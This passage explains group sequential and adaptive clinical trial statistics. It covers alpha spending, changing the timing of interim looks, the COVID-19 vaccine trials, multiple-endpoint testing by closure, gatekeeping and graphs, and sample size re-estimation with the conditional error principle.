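| Interim looks (tumours) | Total alpha spent | Interim cut-off z | Final cut-off z | Final nominal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0005 | 3.46 | 1.96 | 0.050 |
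| 33, as planned | 0.0031 | 2.96 | 1.97 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 0.0080 | 2.65 | 1.98 | 0.047 |
| 33 and 50 | 0.0031, then 0.0200 | 2.96, then 2.34 | 2.02 | 0.044 |

In the last row, the committee might ask for the extra look because a report on side effects is due. The first cut-off has already been used and does not change. The extra look uses alpha that the function would otherwise have released at the end, so the final test becomes slightly stricter. The overall error rate is 5% in all four rows.

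Real trials make the same adjustments. R-universe's *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* recalculates a depression trial in which the interim look came after 59 of 134 patients instead of the planned 67. Looking earlier reduced the alpha spent at that look from 0.02 to 0.0132, out of a one-sided total of 0.1. REPLENISH, a trial of extra protein for critically ill patients, added a third interim look to the two originally planned. Its *Statistical analysis plan for the replacing protein via enteral nutrition* requires a final p-value below 0.0412 to allow for all three.

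When two looks are very close together, their cut-offs are nearly the same, although committee members sometimes worry that the second will be absurd because almost no new alpha is available for it. Proschan and colleagues give the example of a trial with looks at 20%, 40% and 60% of the information, where the O'Brien–Fleming-type function sets the third cut-off at 2.68. Adding a fourth look at 60.01% gives a cut-off of 2.71. A trial that was below 2.68 at the third look has had almost no time to rise above it, so a slightly higher cut-off is enough to make a first crossing at the fourth look very unlikely.

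### Choosing the function or the timing after seeing the results

The committee can change the number and dates of the looks, but researchers must choose the spending function before anyone monitors the data. Suppose z is 2.5 halfway through a trial with a two-sided alpha of 0.05. The cut-off at that look is 2.96 under the O'Brien–Fleming-type function and 2.16 under the Pocock-type function. If researchers could choose after seeing the result, they could declare success using the Pocock-type function. If the result were weak, they could instead choose the O'Brien–Fleming-type function, which has a more lenient final cut-off. Their false-positive rate would then exceed 5%.

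The dates must not depend on the observed treatment effect either. The usual calculation assumes that the amount of information at each look is independent of the estimated effect, as Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020) note in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*. A committee can move a meeting because of holidays or slow recruitment and still meet this condition. For example, a COVID-19 trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban removed its second interim look because patients enrolled quickly (*Randomized Study of Rivaroxaban vs Placebo on Disease Progression and Symptoms Resolution*). Meeting again soon because z came close to the boundary would violate the independence assumption.

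In 1989, Lan and DeMets measured how adding looks when z comes close to the cut-off affects the error rate and power. They studied a one-sided test at 0.025 with looks planned at each quarter of the information, and doubled the number of remaining looks whenever z reached at least 80% of the cut-off without crossing it. After a near miss at the halfway point, for instance, the trial had looks at 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, instead of only 75% and 100%. The error rate and power barely changed under either the Pocock-type or the O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function.

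In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw tested what happens when someone deliberately abuses the flexible timing. In trials with three looks, they fixed the first and last and had a computer search for the second look time that gave the best chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, given the first result. In a later account of this work, Proschan and colleagues write that even this strategy raised the error rate by no more than about 10%, which would turn 2.5% into 2.75%, whereas DeMets and Lan's later account says that a determined abuser could double the error rate, although not with the commonly used spending functions.

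The two accounts are compatible if the false positive rate doubles only with an unusual spending function. Suppose a function spends almost nothing up to an early first look, then jumps to the full one-sided alpha of 0.025 just after it. If z is above 1.96 at the first look, the researchers look again at once, when the cut-off has fallen to about 1.96, and declare success. If z is lower, they wait until the end and test at 1.96 on mostly new data. This gives them two nearly independent chances of a false positive, each of about 2.5%. Smooth functions prevent this because little new alpha becomes available between two looks close together.

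This evidence is reassuring for cases where a committee moves its next meeting earlier because a result almost crossed the stopping boundary. It does not apply to other changes prompted by the results, such as enlarging the trial, which need different methods.

### When the total information is misjudged

The information fraction depends on the total information expected by the end of the trial, which researchers may not know. They can avoid this problem by setting the total number of events in advance. EPHESUS, a trial of the drug eplerenone in 6,632 patients with heart failure after a heart attack, was to end at 1,012 deaths, so its committee could divide the number of deaths at each look by 1,012. Many trials end on a fixed date instead, so statisticians must predict the total.

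RALES, a trial of spironolactone in 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, had such an end date. At the fifth look, 620 patients had died, 269 on the drug and 351 on the placebo. The committee projected 1,088 deaths by the end, which gave an information fraction of 0.57 and an O'Brien–Fleming-type cut-off of 2.79. The observed z was 3.75. The committee recalculated the cut-off under several other reasonable projections, and z exceeded it each time, so uncertainty about the total number of deaths did not affect the decision to recommend stopping.

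A trial underruns when it ends with less information than planned. Proschan and colleagues give an example with a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the power spending function 0.025t^1.5 and an expected 100 deaths. The looks come at 28 and 54 deaths, with cut-offs of 2.678 and 2.433, and the trial then ends at 85. Treating the last analysis as 85% of the information would spend only 0.0196 of the alpha and leave the rest unused. The statisticians instead set the final information fraction to 1 and spend all the remaining alpha. They calculate the correlations from the actual counts, 28/85 and 54/85, which gives a final cut-off of 2.056. This keeps the error rate at 2.5% as long as nobody ended the trial at 85 deaths because the result looked good.

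Overrunning, when a trial collects more information than planned, is harder to deal with. If the statisticians keep using the old total, the trial spends all its alpha too early, and later deaths cannot contribute to the test. In a second example, they expect 80 deaths and hold looks at 20 and 47, by which time they have spent 0.01126 of alpha. They then realise the total will be nearer 95 and, to be cautious, assume 100. With this new total, the second look came at 47% of the information, when the function should have spent only 0.0081.

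That alpha is gone, but the statisticians can spread the remainder over the rest of the trial in the original proportions. If they have spent α_i by the current look, and t_i is the corrected information fraction, the new function from that point on is

α\*_new(t) = α_i + [(α − α_i)/(α − α\*(t_i))] × [α\*(t) − α\*(t_i)]

In the example, the spending function becomes 0.0047 + 0.0203t^1.5. At a third look after 71 deaths, the cumulative alpha spent is 0.0168 and the cut-off is 2.355. Proschan and colleagues advise researchers to overestimate the total information at the design stage, since ending with less than planned is easier to correct than ending with more.

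Investigators could also abuse revisions to the total. If an interim z of 2.5 falls just short of the cut-off, they could predict fewer deaths, which would raise the information fraction and lower the cut-off, perhaps enough for the trial to stop. Because of this risk, and because early death rates are too uncertain to justify a large revision, Proschan and colleagues recommend keeping the projected total unless there is substantial evidence against it.

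Spending alpha by calendar time avoids the projection, but it can miss opportunities to stop early. In a six-year trial with 60 deaths after two years, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function spends a total of only 0.0001 by t = 2/6, which gives a cut-off of 3.72. If those 60 deaths are 60% of the final total, spending by information would give a cut-off of about 2.67.

### The first COVID-19 vaccine trials

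In 2020, the two leading mRNA vaccine trials held their first efficacy look much later than planned. Each compared the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in the vaccine and placebo groups.

| Trial | First look planned | First look held | Final analysis planned | Final analysis held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 32 cases, later at least 62 | 94 | 164 | 170 |
| Moderna | 53 cases | 95 | 151 | 196 |

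Moderna used an O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function with a one-sided alpha of 0.025. The first look was planned at 53 cases, or 35% of the information, when the function would have spent about 0.0002. Infections rose quickly that autumn, and the look came at 95 cases, or 63%, when the function allowed about 0.005. This lowered the cut-off for z from about 3.6 to 2.6. The committee found 5 cases in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group, a difference large enough to cross either cut-off.

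Pfizer and BioNTech deliberately changed their trial's schedule. They had planned to analyse the data after only 32 cases, which Fortune (2020) reported was controversial among medical experts and earlier than other companies intended. After talks with the FDA, they dropped that look and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases (Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020). Pfizer paused testing participants' samples during the talks, and by the time the talks ended there were 94 cases to analyse. The companies made the change before any efficacy analysis, so the observed effect could not have influenced it.

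Pfizer's trial used a Bayesian design with no spending function. Success required a posterior probability above 99.5% at an interim look, or above 98.6% at the final analysis, that the vaccine prevented more than 30% of cases. These thresholds correspond to z values of roughly 2.6 and 2.2, so the trial could have stopped far more easily at 32 cases than Moderna's could at 53. The thresholds held the Type I error rate at 2.5% over the full schedule, so removing a look without changing the thresholds could only lower the error rate. Each threshold also translates into a minimum observed efficacy for a given number of cases. The observed efficacy at 94 cases was over 90%, and the nearest minimum in the protocol was 62.7% at 92 cases, a Pfizer spokesperson told Castaneda, a journalist at Clinical Trials Arena.

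Both trials continued after crossing their boundaries. Pfizer and BioNTech wanted more data on other outcomes, and their final analysis found 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. In theory, once a trial has crossed its boundary, investigators may reject the null hypothesis whatever the later data show. DeMets and Lan acknowledge that clinicians, and even some statisticians, are uncomfortable with this when the later results are weaker. A committee that continues the trial can instead give up the early claim and recover the alpha spent on it. The statisticians then recalculate the remaining cut-offs as if success had been impossible at the earlier looks. In HELP-GC, this would return the final nominal level from 0.049 to 0.05.

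## Testing several endpoints: closed testing, gatekeeping and interim looks

A spending function controls the false positive rate for one hypothesis. Most trials test several, because investigators measure more than one outcome (endpoint), compare several doses with a placebo, or analyse a subgroup as well as all the patients. Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive, just as every extra look at the data does.

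The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection among the hypotheses tested. If researchers test m independent endpoints at level α and the drug affects none of them, it equals

1 − (1 − α)^m

If a drug has no effect on any endpoint and each endpoint is tested at a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, the chance of at least one false positive (the familywise error rate) is about 5% for two independent endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten, according to FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). The rate also rises when endpoints are correlated, but possibly by less. A drug may work on some endpoints and not others, so statisticians ask for "strong" control, which keeps the familywise error rate at or below alpha whichever null hypotheses are true.

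### Any success or every success

How much correction a trial needs depends on what counts as success. Suppose a treatment for burns might speed up healing or reduce scarring, and either benefit would justify approval. The drug then has two chances to succeed by luck, and the researchers must divide alpha between them. The simplest division is the Bonferroni method, which gives hypothesis H_i a share α_i, with the shares adding up to α. The proof takes one line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

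Pr(at least one false rejection) ≤ sum of α_i over the true null hypotheses ≤ α

This holds whatever the correlation between the endpoints. The shares can be unequal, provided the researchers set them in advance.

Migraine trials often follow the opposite rule. A drug counts as effective only if it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Under this all-must-pass rule, which statisticians call an intersection-union test, researchers may test each endpoint at full alpha. To see why, suppose the claim of success is false. Then the drug has no effect on at least one endpoint, say endpoint j. The researchers cannot declare success without rejecting H_j, so

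Pr(false success) ≤ Pr(rejecting H_j) ≤ α

The proof covers only the claim that the drug works on both endpoints. If the drug passes on pain and fails on nausea, and the researchers still announce the pain result as a success, they are letting either endpoint suffice without dividing alpha between the two.

Requiring a trial to pass on every endpoint reduces its power. With an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, the chance of passing both is 64%. Raising each to 90% gives 81%, but with five endpoints at 90% the chance of passing all of them is 59%. The loss is smaller when the endpoints are positively correlated. Some people have suggested compensating by testing each endpoint at 6% or 7% instead of 5%, but the FDA does not accept this. If a drug relieves pain so well that it always passes that test but has no effect on the other endpoint, the trial succeeds falsely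 whenever the other test does, so the error rate is the full 6% or 7%.

Researchers can avoid multiple tests by combining several outcomes into one composite endpoint, but the result may be harder to interpret. In RENAAL, a trial of losartan in patients with diabetic kidney disease, the composite was a doubling of serum creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), end-stage kidney disease or death. Of patients' first events, 52% were doublings of creatinine and 29% were deaths. A benefit on the composite could therefore come mainly from its least serious component.

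### The closure principle

Bonferroni is often stricter than it needs to be. In 1976 Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published a general way to recover some of the lost power, the closure principle, which underlies most of the methods in this section. It works as follows:

1. List every combination of the null hypotheses. With two endpoints these are H₁, H₂ and the intersection H₁∩H₂, which states that the drug affects neither. With m endpoints there are 2^m − 1 combinations.
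2. Choose in advance a test at level α for each combination.
3. Reject an individual hypothesis only if the tests reject every combination that contains it.

To prove this, let T be the combination of all the true null hypotheses. Falsely rejecting any one of them requires rejecting T, since T contains it. But T is itself true, so its test rejects it with probability at most α. The probability of making any false rejection is therefore also at most α, with no correction needed for the number of combinations.

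Applying Bonferroni to each combination gives Holm's procedure. Suppose the burns trial has a one-sided alpha of 0.025 and p-values of 0.010 for healing and 0.020 for scarring. Plain Bonferroni compares both with 0.0125, so only healing succeeds. Under closure, the healing result is enough to reject the intersection. Each endpoint's own test then needs only p ≤ 0.025, so both succeed. In general, Holm's procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next smallest with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.

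Hochberg's procedure uses the same cut-offs as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. With p-values of 0.020 and 0.022, for example, it would declare both results significant, where Holm's would declare neither. Its error control, unlike Holm's, depends on how the endpoints are correlated, and the error rate can exceed alpha when the correlation is negative.

### Testing in a fixed order

Researchers can also put the hypotheses in order and test each at full alpha, stopping at the first non-significant result. This is also a closed test, in which the earliest hypothesis in each combination receives all the alpha. The protocol *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent* uses such a sequence for a trial in elite athletes. The investigators test cognitive anxiety at one assessment, then at a later one to see whether the effect lasts,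 then physical anxiety, then self-confidence, each at a two-sided 5%. If a test is not significant, they report the remaining outcomes only descriptively.

A bad order can make a trial miss a result that Bonferroni would have accepted. If the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second 0.001, testing stops at the first, and neither endpoint can be declared significant. The order can't be switched afterwards, because always putting the smaller of two p-values first amounts to testing both endpoints at full alpha, which gives an error rate of about 5% instead of 2.5% when they are independent.

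Gatekeeping extends the idea from single hypotheses to ordered groups, usually a primary group that decides whether the drug works and a secondary group that describes further benefits. Researchers test the secondary group only if the primary group succeeds. Dmitrienko, Tamhane and Wiens (2008) developed general procedures for groups tested in several stages. There are two basic forms:

- **Serial gatekeeping.** Every primary endpoint must succeed at full alpha before the secondary group opens, and that group then receives the full alpha. If any primary null hypothesis is true, a false claim of any kind requires rejecting it first, which happens with probability at most α. If none is true, only the secondary tests can go wrong, and Holm or another suitable method holds their error at α.
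- **Parallel gatekeeping.** One primary success is enough to open the secondary group, but only the alpha from the successful tests passes on. With two primary endpoints at 0.0125 each, a single success leaves 0.0125 for the secondary group. The other 0.0125 has already paid for a primary test that could have given a false positive.

Holm's procedure does not suit the primary group in parallel gatekeeping, because it moves alpha from a successful primary test to the remaining primary tests and leaves none for the secondary endpoints unless every primary test succeeds. Statisticians therefore use plain Bonferroni for the primary group, or a "truncated" Holm procedure that reserves some alpha for the secondary endpoints.

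### Passing alpha along a graph

When a trial has several doses and endpoints, written rules about which success allows which test become hard to follow. Bretz and colleagues, and independently Burman and colleagues, proposed drawing the rules as a graph. Each hypothesis is a node with a share of α. An arrow from H_i to H_j has a weight g_ij, the fraction of H_i's share that moves to H_j if the researchers reject H_i. The shares add up to at most α, and the weights leaving any node add up to at most 1.

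After rejecting H_j, the researchers delete its node and update what remains. For every other hypothesis l, and every pair l and i:

new α_l = α_l + α_j g_jl

new g_li = (g_li + g_lj g_ji)/(1 − g_lj g_jl)

The first formula moves the deleted node's alpha to the remaining nodes. The second joins each arrow that led into the deleted node to the arrows that led out of it, and its denominator adjusts for alpha that would otherwise have returned to the node it came from. If the denominator is zero, the new weight is zero.

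Bretz, Posch and colleagues (2011), in *Graphical approaches for multiple comparison procedures*, work through a graph with two doses and two levels of endpoint. Applied to the blood pressure drug, H₁ and H₂ could be the null hypotheses for blood pressure at the low and high dose, and H₃ and H₄ those for a secondary outcome, such as kidney function, at the same doses. H₁ and H₂ start with half of alpha each, and H₃ and H₄ with none. All the arrows have weight 1:

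- H₁ → H₃ and H₂ → H₄, so a dose must succeed on blood pressure before researchers test its effect on the kidneys.
- H₃ → H₂ and H₄ → H₁, so a dose that succeeds on both outcomes gives its alpha to the other dose.

The published example tests each dose's effect on blood pressure at 0.0125, half of the one-sided alpha of 0.025. Both the high dose (p = 0.005) and the low dose (p = 0.01) meet this threshold, so each dose's 0.0125 is transferred to its own secondary hypothesis. The secondary p-values, 0.1 and 0.5, are both above 0.0125, so the procedure ends with only the two blood pressure hypotheses rejected.

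A different set of results makes more use of the arrows. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.005, 0.10 and 0.010. The low dose now fails on blood pressure at first, because 0.020 is above 0.0125, but it gets another chance:

| Step | Alpha for H₁ (p = 0.020) | Alpha for H₂ (p = 0.005) | Alpha for H₃ (p = 0.10) | Alpha for H₄ (p = 0.010) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0 | Reject H₂ |
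| 2 | 0.0125 | – | 0 | 0.0125 | Reject H₄ |
| 3 | 0.025 | – | 0 | – | Reject H₁ |
| 4 | – | – | 0.025 | – | Keep H₃ and stop |

The graph is a shortcut for a closed test. The researchers may reject H₁ only if they can reject all eight combinations of hypotheses that contain it. Four of these also contain H₂, whose p-value of 0.005 is below the 0.0125 it receives in each. Two more contain H₄ but not H₂, and H₄'s p-value of 0.010 is below the 0.0125 it receives there. The last two are H₁∩H₃ and H₁ alone, where H₁ receives the whole 0.025 and its p-value of 0.020 is below that. The full closed test would require testing 15 combinations, but the graph reaches the same decisions in at most four rejections. Bretz and colleagues add that when more than one hypothesis can be rejected, the order of rejection makes no difference.

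The same kind of graph can represent most of the earlier methods. Two nodes with half of alpha each and arrows in both directions give Holm's procedure, while a chain with all of alpha initially on the first node gives the fixed sequence. Researchers usually choose the shares of alpha and the arrows according to clinical importance. *Gain-function optimisation of graphical multiple testing procedures for confirmatory clinical trials* (2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem instead. Either way, researchers must settle the graph before they see the results.

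### Why a secondary endpoint needs its own boundary

Gatekeeping can fail when a trial has interim looks. Suppose a trial has one primary and one secondary endpoint, tested in that order, and one interim look halfway through. The researchers use an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for the primary endpoint. Whenever the primary endpoint crosses this boundary, they stop the trial and test the secondary endpoint once, at the full one-sided 2.5% level. Hung, Wang and O'Neill showed in 2007 that the familywise error rate can then exceed alpha, even though the order is fixed and the secondary endpoint is tested only once.

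The problem is that the primary result determines when the secondary endpoint is tested. If the two endpoints are positively correlated, the trial tends to stop when the secondary result also looks good by chance. *Testing a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint in a Group Sequential Design* (Tamhane et al., 2010) found that with two looks, the error is greatest when the correlation between the endpoints is 1.

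Suppose the two endpoints are perfectly correlated, and the primary cut-offs are 2.80 halfway and 1.98 at the end. The drug has no effect on the secondary endpoint and a modest effect on the primary one, which adds 0.84 to the primary z statistic halfway and 1.18 at the end. The primary z is then always the secondary z plus this amount. Halfway, the primary z crosses 2.80 exactly when the secondary z passes 1.96. If that doesn't happen, the trial continues, and a secondary z above 1.96 at the end means a primary z above 3.14, which exceeds the 1.98 cut-off. The researchers therefore make a false secondary claim whenever the secondary z exceeds 1.96 at either look. The probability is half the 8.31% for two uncorrected two-sided looks, or about 4.2%.

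The error rate for the secondary endpoint depends heavily on the size of the drug's effect on the primary endpoint. If the drug has no primary effect, any secondary claim requires a false primary rejection first, so the error stays within 2.5%. If the effect is enormous, the trial always stops halfway, so the secondary endpoint has only one possible test. If the effect is large enough for 90% power and the endpoints are perfectly correlated, the error is only about 2.7%. The inflation is worst for drugs that work less well than planned, and researchers cannot know beforehand whether theirs is one of them. There is no inflation when the endpoints are independent, because the timing of the secondary test is then unrelated to the secondary result.

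The closure principle requires a test of the secondary hypothesis alone that has level α over the whole trial. A rule that can reject at 1.96 at either look exceeds that level, so Glimm, Maurer and Bretz (2010) gave the secondary endpoint its own group sequential boundary, also at the full α. When the primary endpoint succeeds, researchers compare the secondary z with the secondary cut-off for that look. Under the secondary null hypothesis, the probability that z ever crosses this boundary is at most α, so the timing of the primary result can no longer raise the error above α.

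The primary and secondary endpoints can have boundaries of different shapes. If both use an O'Brien–Fleming boundary and the trial stops halfway, the secondary endpoint needs a z-score of 2.80, which few secondary endpoints will reach. Using a Pocock boundary for the secondary endpoint lowers this to 2.18 but makes the final cut-off stricter. Researchers can also keep collecting data on the secondary endpoint after the primary one has succeeded, and test it again at later looks.

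### Graphs with interim looks

Maurer and Bretz (2013) extended the method to any graph. Each hypothesis has a family of spending functions, one for each amount of alpha it might be assigned. When rejecting another hypothesis increases its alpha, statisticians switch to the function for the new total and recalculate its cut-offs, which must become more lenient.

*Multiplicity for a Group Sequential Trial with Biomarker Subpopulations* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical cancer trial that tests survival both in all patients and in those with a particular biomarker. Each test has an alpha of 1.25%, with looks at 50%, 75% and 100% of the deaths. The O'Brien–Fleming-type cut-offs are 3.35, 2.67 and 2.28. If one test is successful and its alpha passes to the other, the other's cut-offs fall to 2.96, 2.36 and 2.01. Software such as *graphMTP* (2026) now handles the graph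 and the boundaries together and keeps a record of each analysis.

When alpha is passed between hypotheses in a trial with several looks, a hypothesis may have had a strong result at an early look, when it had no alpha, and a weaker one by the time it receives some. This raises the question of whether the early result can still be used to reject it. *Informative simultaneous confidence intervals in graphical group sequential test procedures* (Kluge and Brannath, 2026) illustrates this with four doses tested in a fixed order at 0.025, over two looks. It uses repeated p-values. The repeated p-value at a look is the smallest overall alpha at which the result at that look would have crossed the boundary.

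| Dose | Look 1 | Look 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the first look, dose 1 succeeds and dose 2 fails. At the second, dose 2 succeeds and passes the alpha to dose 3, whose current value of 0.03 is too high. If the researchers may use only current results for hypotheses they have not yet rejected, they stop with two successes. If they may also use earlier results, dose 3 succeeds on its earlier value of 0.02 and dose 4 then succeeds too, for a total of four. A third rule restarts the sequence at each look and uses only current data. If the researchers have continued to follow dose 1, this rule gives no successes, because dose 1's value is now 0.03.

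All three rules keep the familywise error rate within 2.5%, so error control doesn't determine which is best. Glimm, Maurer and Bretz advised against looking back, because a claim based on a result that has since faded is hard to defend and the gain in power is very small. Kluge and Brannath point out that this advice is inconsistent when follow-up continues, because dose 1 can keep an early success that has faded but dose 3 can't. They propose using earlier successes only to decide how much alpha each hypothesis receives, then retesting every success on its latest data. In the example, this method accepts doses 2 and 4 but not 1 and 3, which clinicians who chose the order deliberately may find odd. Researchers need to choose a rule before the first look, because the same data can give anything from zero to four successes depending on the rule.

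### Progression-free and overall survival

Cancer trials often test both progression-free survival and overall survival, the time until death from any cause. Deaths accumulate slowly, so progression-free survival gives an earlier answer. The two endpoints are closely related, because every death without earlier progression counts as an event for both, but the Bonferroni correction ignores this relationship.

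When one population lies inside another, as in the biomarker trial, statisticians can calculate the correlation between the test statistics from the number of shared events. Chen and colleagues used this correlation to raise the significance level for each population from 1.25% to 1.53% while keeping the familywise error rate at 2.5%. This reduced the number of deaths needed among all patients from 434 to 415, or about 4.4%. For progression-free and overall survival, there is no such simple formula for the correlation. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate it from the trial's own data, even when the number of events determines the date of each analysis.

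The design splits the one-sided alpha of 2.5% into 0.5% for progression-free survival and 2% for overall survival, and the trial succeeds if either endpoint does. The first analysis happens after a set number of progressions or deaths, and the second after a set number of deaths. Each endpoint has two spending functions, one for its initial share and one for the full 2.5% it receives if the other endpoint succeeds. The statisticians then use the estimated correlation to relax the cut-offs until the test of the intersection hypothesis uses the full 2.5%.

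They compared the design with simpler ones in simulations of 100,000 trials each. In the first scenario, with analyses at 433 progression-free survival events and 630 deaths, the chances of success were:

| Method | Overall survival | At least one endpoint | Both endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 80.7% | 89.6% | 70.5% |
| Bonferroni, passing on alpha | 82.3% | 89.6% | 72.0% |
| Passing on alpha and using the correlation | 82.6% | 90.0% | 72.0% |
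| Overall survival only, at 2.5% | 83.1% | 83.1% | – |

Most of the improvement comes from passing alpha on, which researchers can do with the ordinary graph. Using the correlation adds about 0.4 percentage points for overall survival. Together, the two changes reduce the number of deaths needed for 80% power on overall survival by about 5% across four scenarios, in one case from 630 to 594.

The timing of the extra alpha had a larger practical effect. After an early success on progression-free survival, the investigators can spend its 0.5% alpha on overall survival immediately or save it for the final test. In the same scenario, spending it immediately gave the trial a 43% chance of ending at the first analysis with both endpoints successful and barely changed the power for overall survival.

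With fewer than about 500 patients, the new method's error rate slightly exceeded 2.5%. The ordinary log-rank test, the standard comparison of survival curves, showed a similar excess. Danzer and colleagues also warn against using the first analysis to recalculate the sample size. Progression-free survival helps predict which patients will die later, so investigators who enlarge the trial after seeing those results are using partial information about the final result, and the calculated cut-offs no longer guarantee the error rate.

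## Changing a trial midway without losing error control

A spending function lets a committee change the timing of its looks, but it does not cover enlarging the trial in response to the results at a look. Suppose the blood pressure researchers plan a single final test on 200 patients per arm. Halfway through, with 100 patients per arm, the drug is ahead by 1.4 mmHg (z = 1.0), less than the 3 mmHg they had hoped for. If the true benefit is nearer 2 mmHg, the planned trial will probably fail to detect it, so adding patients seems sensible. Statisticians call this sample size re-estimation.

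### How enlarging a trial inflates the error

Let Z₁ be the z statistic at the interim look, Y the z statistic from the new patients alone, and r the number of new patients for each earlier one. The ordinary test pools everyone and finds in the drug's favour when

(Z₁ + √r × Y)/√(1 + r) > 1.96

Under the original plan r = 1, and a trial at Z₁ = 1.0 needs Y > 1.77, which happens 3.8% of the time if the drug is useless. If the researchers add 284 patients per arm instead of 100, they need only Y > 1.69, and the chance rises to 4.6%. Adding patients gives a weak first half less weight in the final result. After a strong first half, the researchers can instead stop before chance lowers the result.

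Proschan and Hunsberger worked out the worst case in 1995. For Z₁ between 0 and 1.96, the choice of r most likely to produce a false positive is (1.96/Z₁)² − 1, and the test then rejects whenever Z₁² + Y² exceeds 1.96². With a useless drug this sum is large enough 14.7% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases, or 3.7% of all trials, both Z₁ and Y are positive. Trials in which one of them is negative and the other exceeds 1.96 add 2.5%, because researchers can stop at once on a strong first half or swamp a negative one with new patients. The maximum error rate is therefore

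α_max = α + ¼ exp(−z_α²/2) = 0.025 + 0.037 = 0.062

The draft guideline published by the FDA repeats the warning that an unadjusted analysis can more than double the error rate. Tighter limits on changes to the sample size make this increase smaller. If the researchers may enlarge the trial but never shrink it, the same calculation gives an error rate of at most 4.3%. If they may at most double its size, the maximum is 3.1%.

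The cut-off of 1.96 fails because the pooled statistic no longer follows a normal distribution. *Effect of Interim Adaptations in Group Sequential Designs* (Tarima and Flournoy, 2019) describes the statistic's distribution after an interim decision as a mixture of truncated normal distributions, one for each course the trial could have taken.

### Resizing without seeing the effect

Researchers avoid most of this problem if they recalculate the sample size from blinded data, which do not show how the two arms compare. The standard deviation is often the uncertain assumption. If the pooled data suggest 12 mmHg instead of 10, the sample needed for 90% power to detect a 3 mmHg benefit rises from 234 to 337 patients per arm. The pooled figure slightly overstates the standard deviation within each arm because it includes the difference between the arms. With a true standard deviation of 10 mmHg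 and a benefit of 3 mmHg, the pooled figure is about 10.1 mmHg.

The ordinary test is often still adequate after a blinded change of this kind. But according to the FDA draft, a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one, may need a different analysis. Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic*, advised investigators with disrupted trials to consider blinded changes first. Pooled data can reveal missed visits, dropouts or a shift in the kind of patients enrolling, and investigators can respond with a larger sample or a more robust analysis.

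### Combining p-values from separate stages

When the decision does depend on the treatment effect, researchers can protect the error rate by separately analysing the patients from before and after the look, as Bauer and Köhne proposed in 1994. The first group gives a one-sided p-value, p₁, and the second gives another, p₂. If the drug is useless, p₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever p₁ was and however many new patients the researchers chose to enrol. The two p-values are therefore independent, and the researchers can combine them with a rule they fixed beforehand.

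Bauer and Köhne used Fisher's rule, which rejects the null hypothesis when p₁ × p₂ is at most c. The constant solves

c(1 − ln c) = α

and equals 0.0038 for a one-sided alpha of 0.025. In the blood pressure trial, Z₁ = 1.0 corresponds to p₁ = 0.159, so the new patients must give p₂ ≤ 0.0038/0.159 = 0.024. If p₁ is itself below 0.0038, the trial can stop for success, because p₂ cannot exceed 1 and the product is already small enough.

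The second-stage p-value need not be exactly uniform. *Adaptive Designs in Fast-Track Registration Processes for Digital Health Applications* (2025) gives the general condition that, under the null hypothesis and for any value of Z₁, the second-stage statistic must be no more likely than a standard normal variable to exceed any given threshold.

### Weights fixed in advance

Cui, Hung and Wang (1999) kept the familiar z statistic but fixed the weight of each stage before the trial:

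Z\* = w₁Z₁ + w₂Y, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

The weights come from the original plan. For a look at the halfway point, both are √0.5, or 0.707. If the researchers follow the plan, Z\* equals the ordinary z statistic. If they change the size of the second stage, Y still has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so Z\* does too, and 1.96 remains the correct cut-off. A trial with Z₁ = 1.0 needs Y > 1.77 whether it adds 100 patients per arm or 1,000.

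The weights also work with a group sequential design, and its original cut-offs stay valid. Researchers do not have to follow a particular formula for changing the sample size, which is why the FDA draft generally recommends tests of this kind. However, fixed weights only handle changes in sample size, as *Exact inference for adaptive group sequential designs* points out. To add or move looks, change the spending function or focus on a subgroup, researchers need the more general method that Müller and Schäfer published in 2001.

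### The conditional error principle

The conditional error is the probability, given the data so far and a true null hypothesis, that the original plan would end in rejection. Write it as A(z₁) for an interim result z₁. Averaged over all the interim results a useless drug could produce, it must equal the error rate of the whole plan:

∫ A(z₁)φ(z₁) dz₁ = α

where φ is the standard normal density. Now suppose the researchers replace the rest of the trial with a new design, which has a probability B(z₁) of falsely rejecting. If B(z₁) is at most A(z₁) for every interim result, then

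overall error rate = ∫ B(z₁)φ(z₁) dz₁ ≤ ∫ A(z₁)φ(z₁) dz₁ = α

The argument holds whatever the researchers' reason for changing the design, and whether or not they foresaw the change. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) stresses that the principle applies even if the original plan had no interim analysis.

Proschan and Hunsberger had introduced conditional error functions in 1995, but researchers had to choose the function before the trial. Müller and Schäfer read it off the existing plan. For a plan with one final test at cut-off c and a look at information fraction t,

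A(z₁) = 1 − Φ((c − √t × z₁)/√(1 − t))

With c = 1.96, t = 0.5 and z₁ = 1.0, the fraction is (1.960 − 0.707)/0.707 = 1.77, and A = 0.038. The researchers may therefore redesign the second stage however they like, provided they test it at a one-sided level of 3.8% or less.

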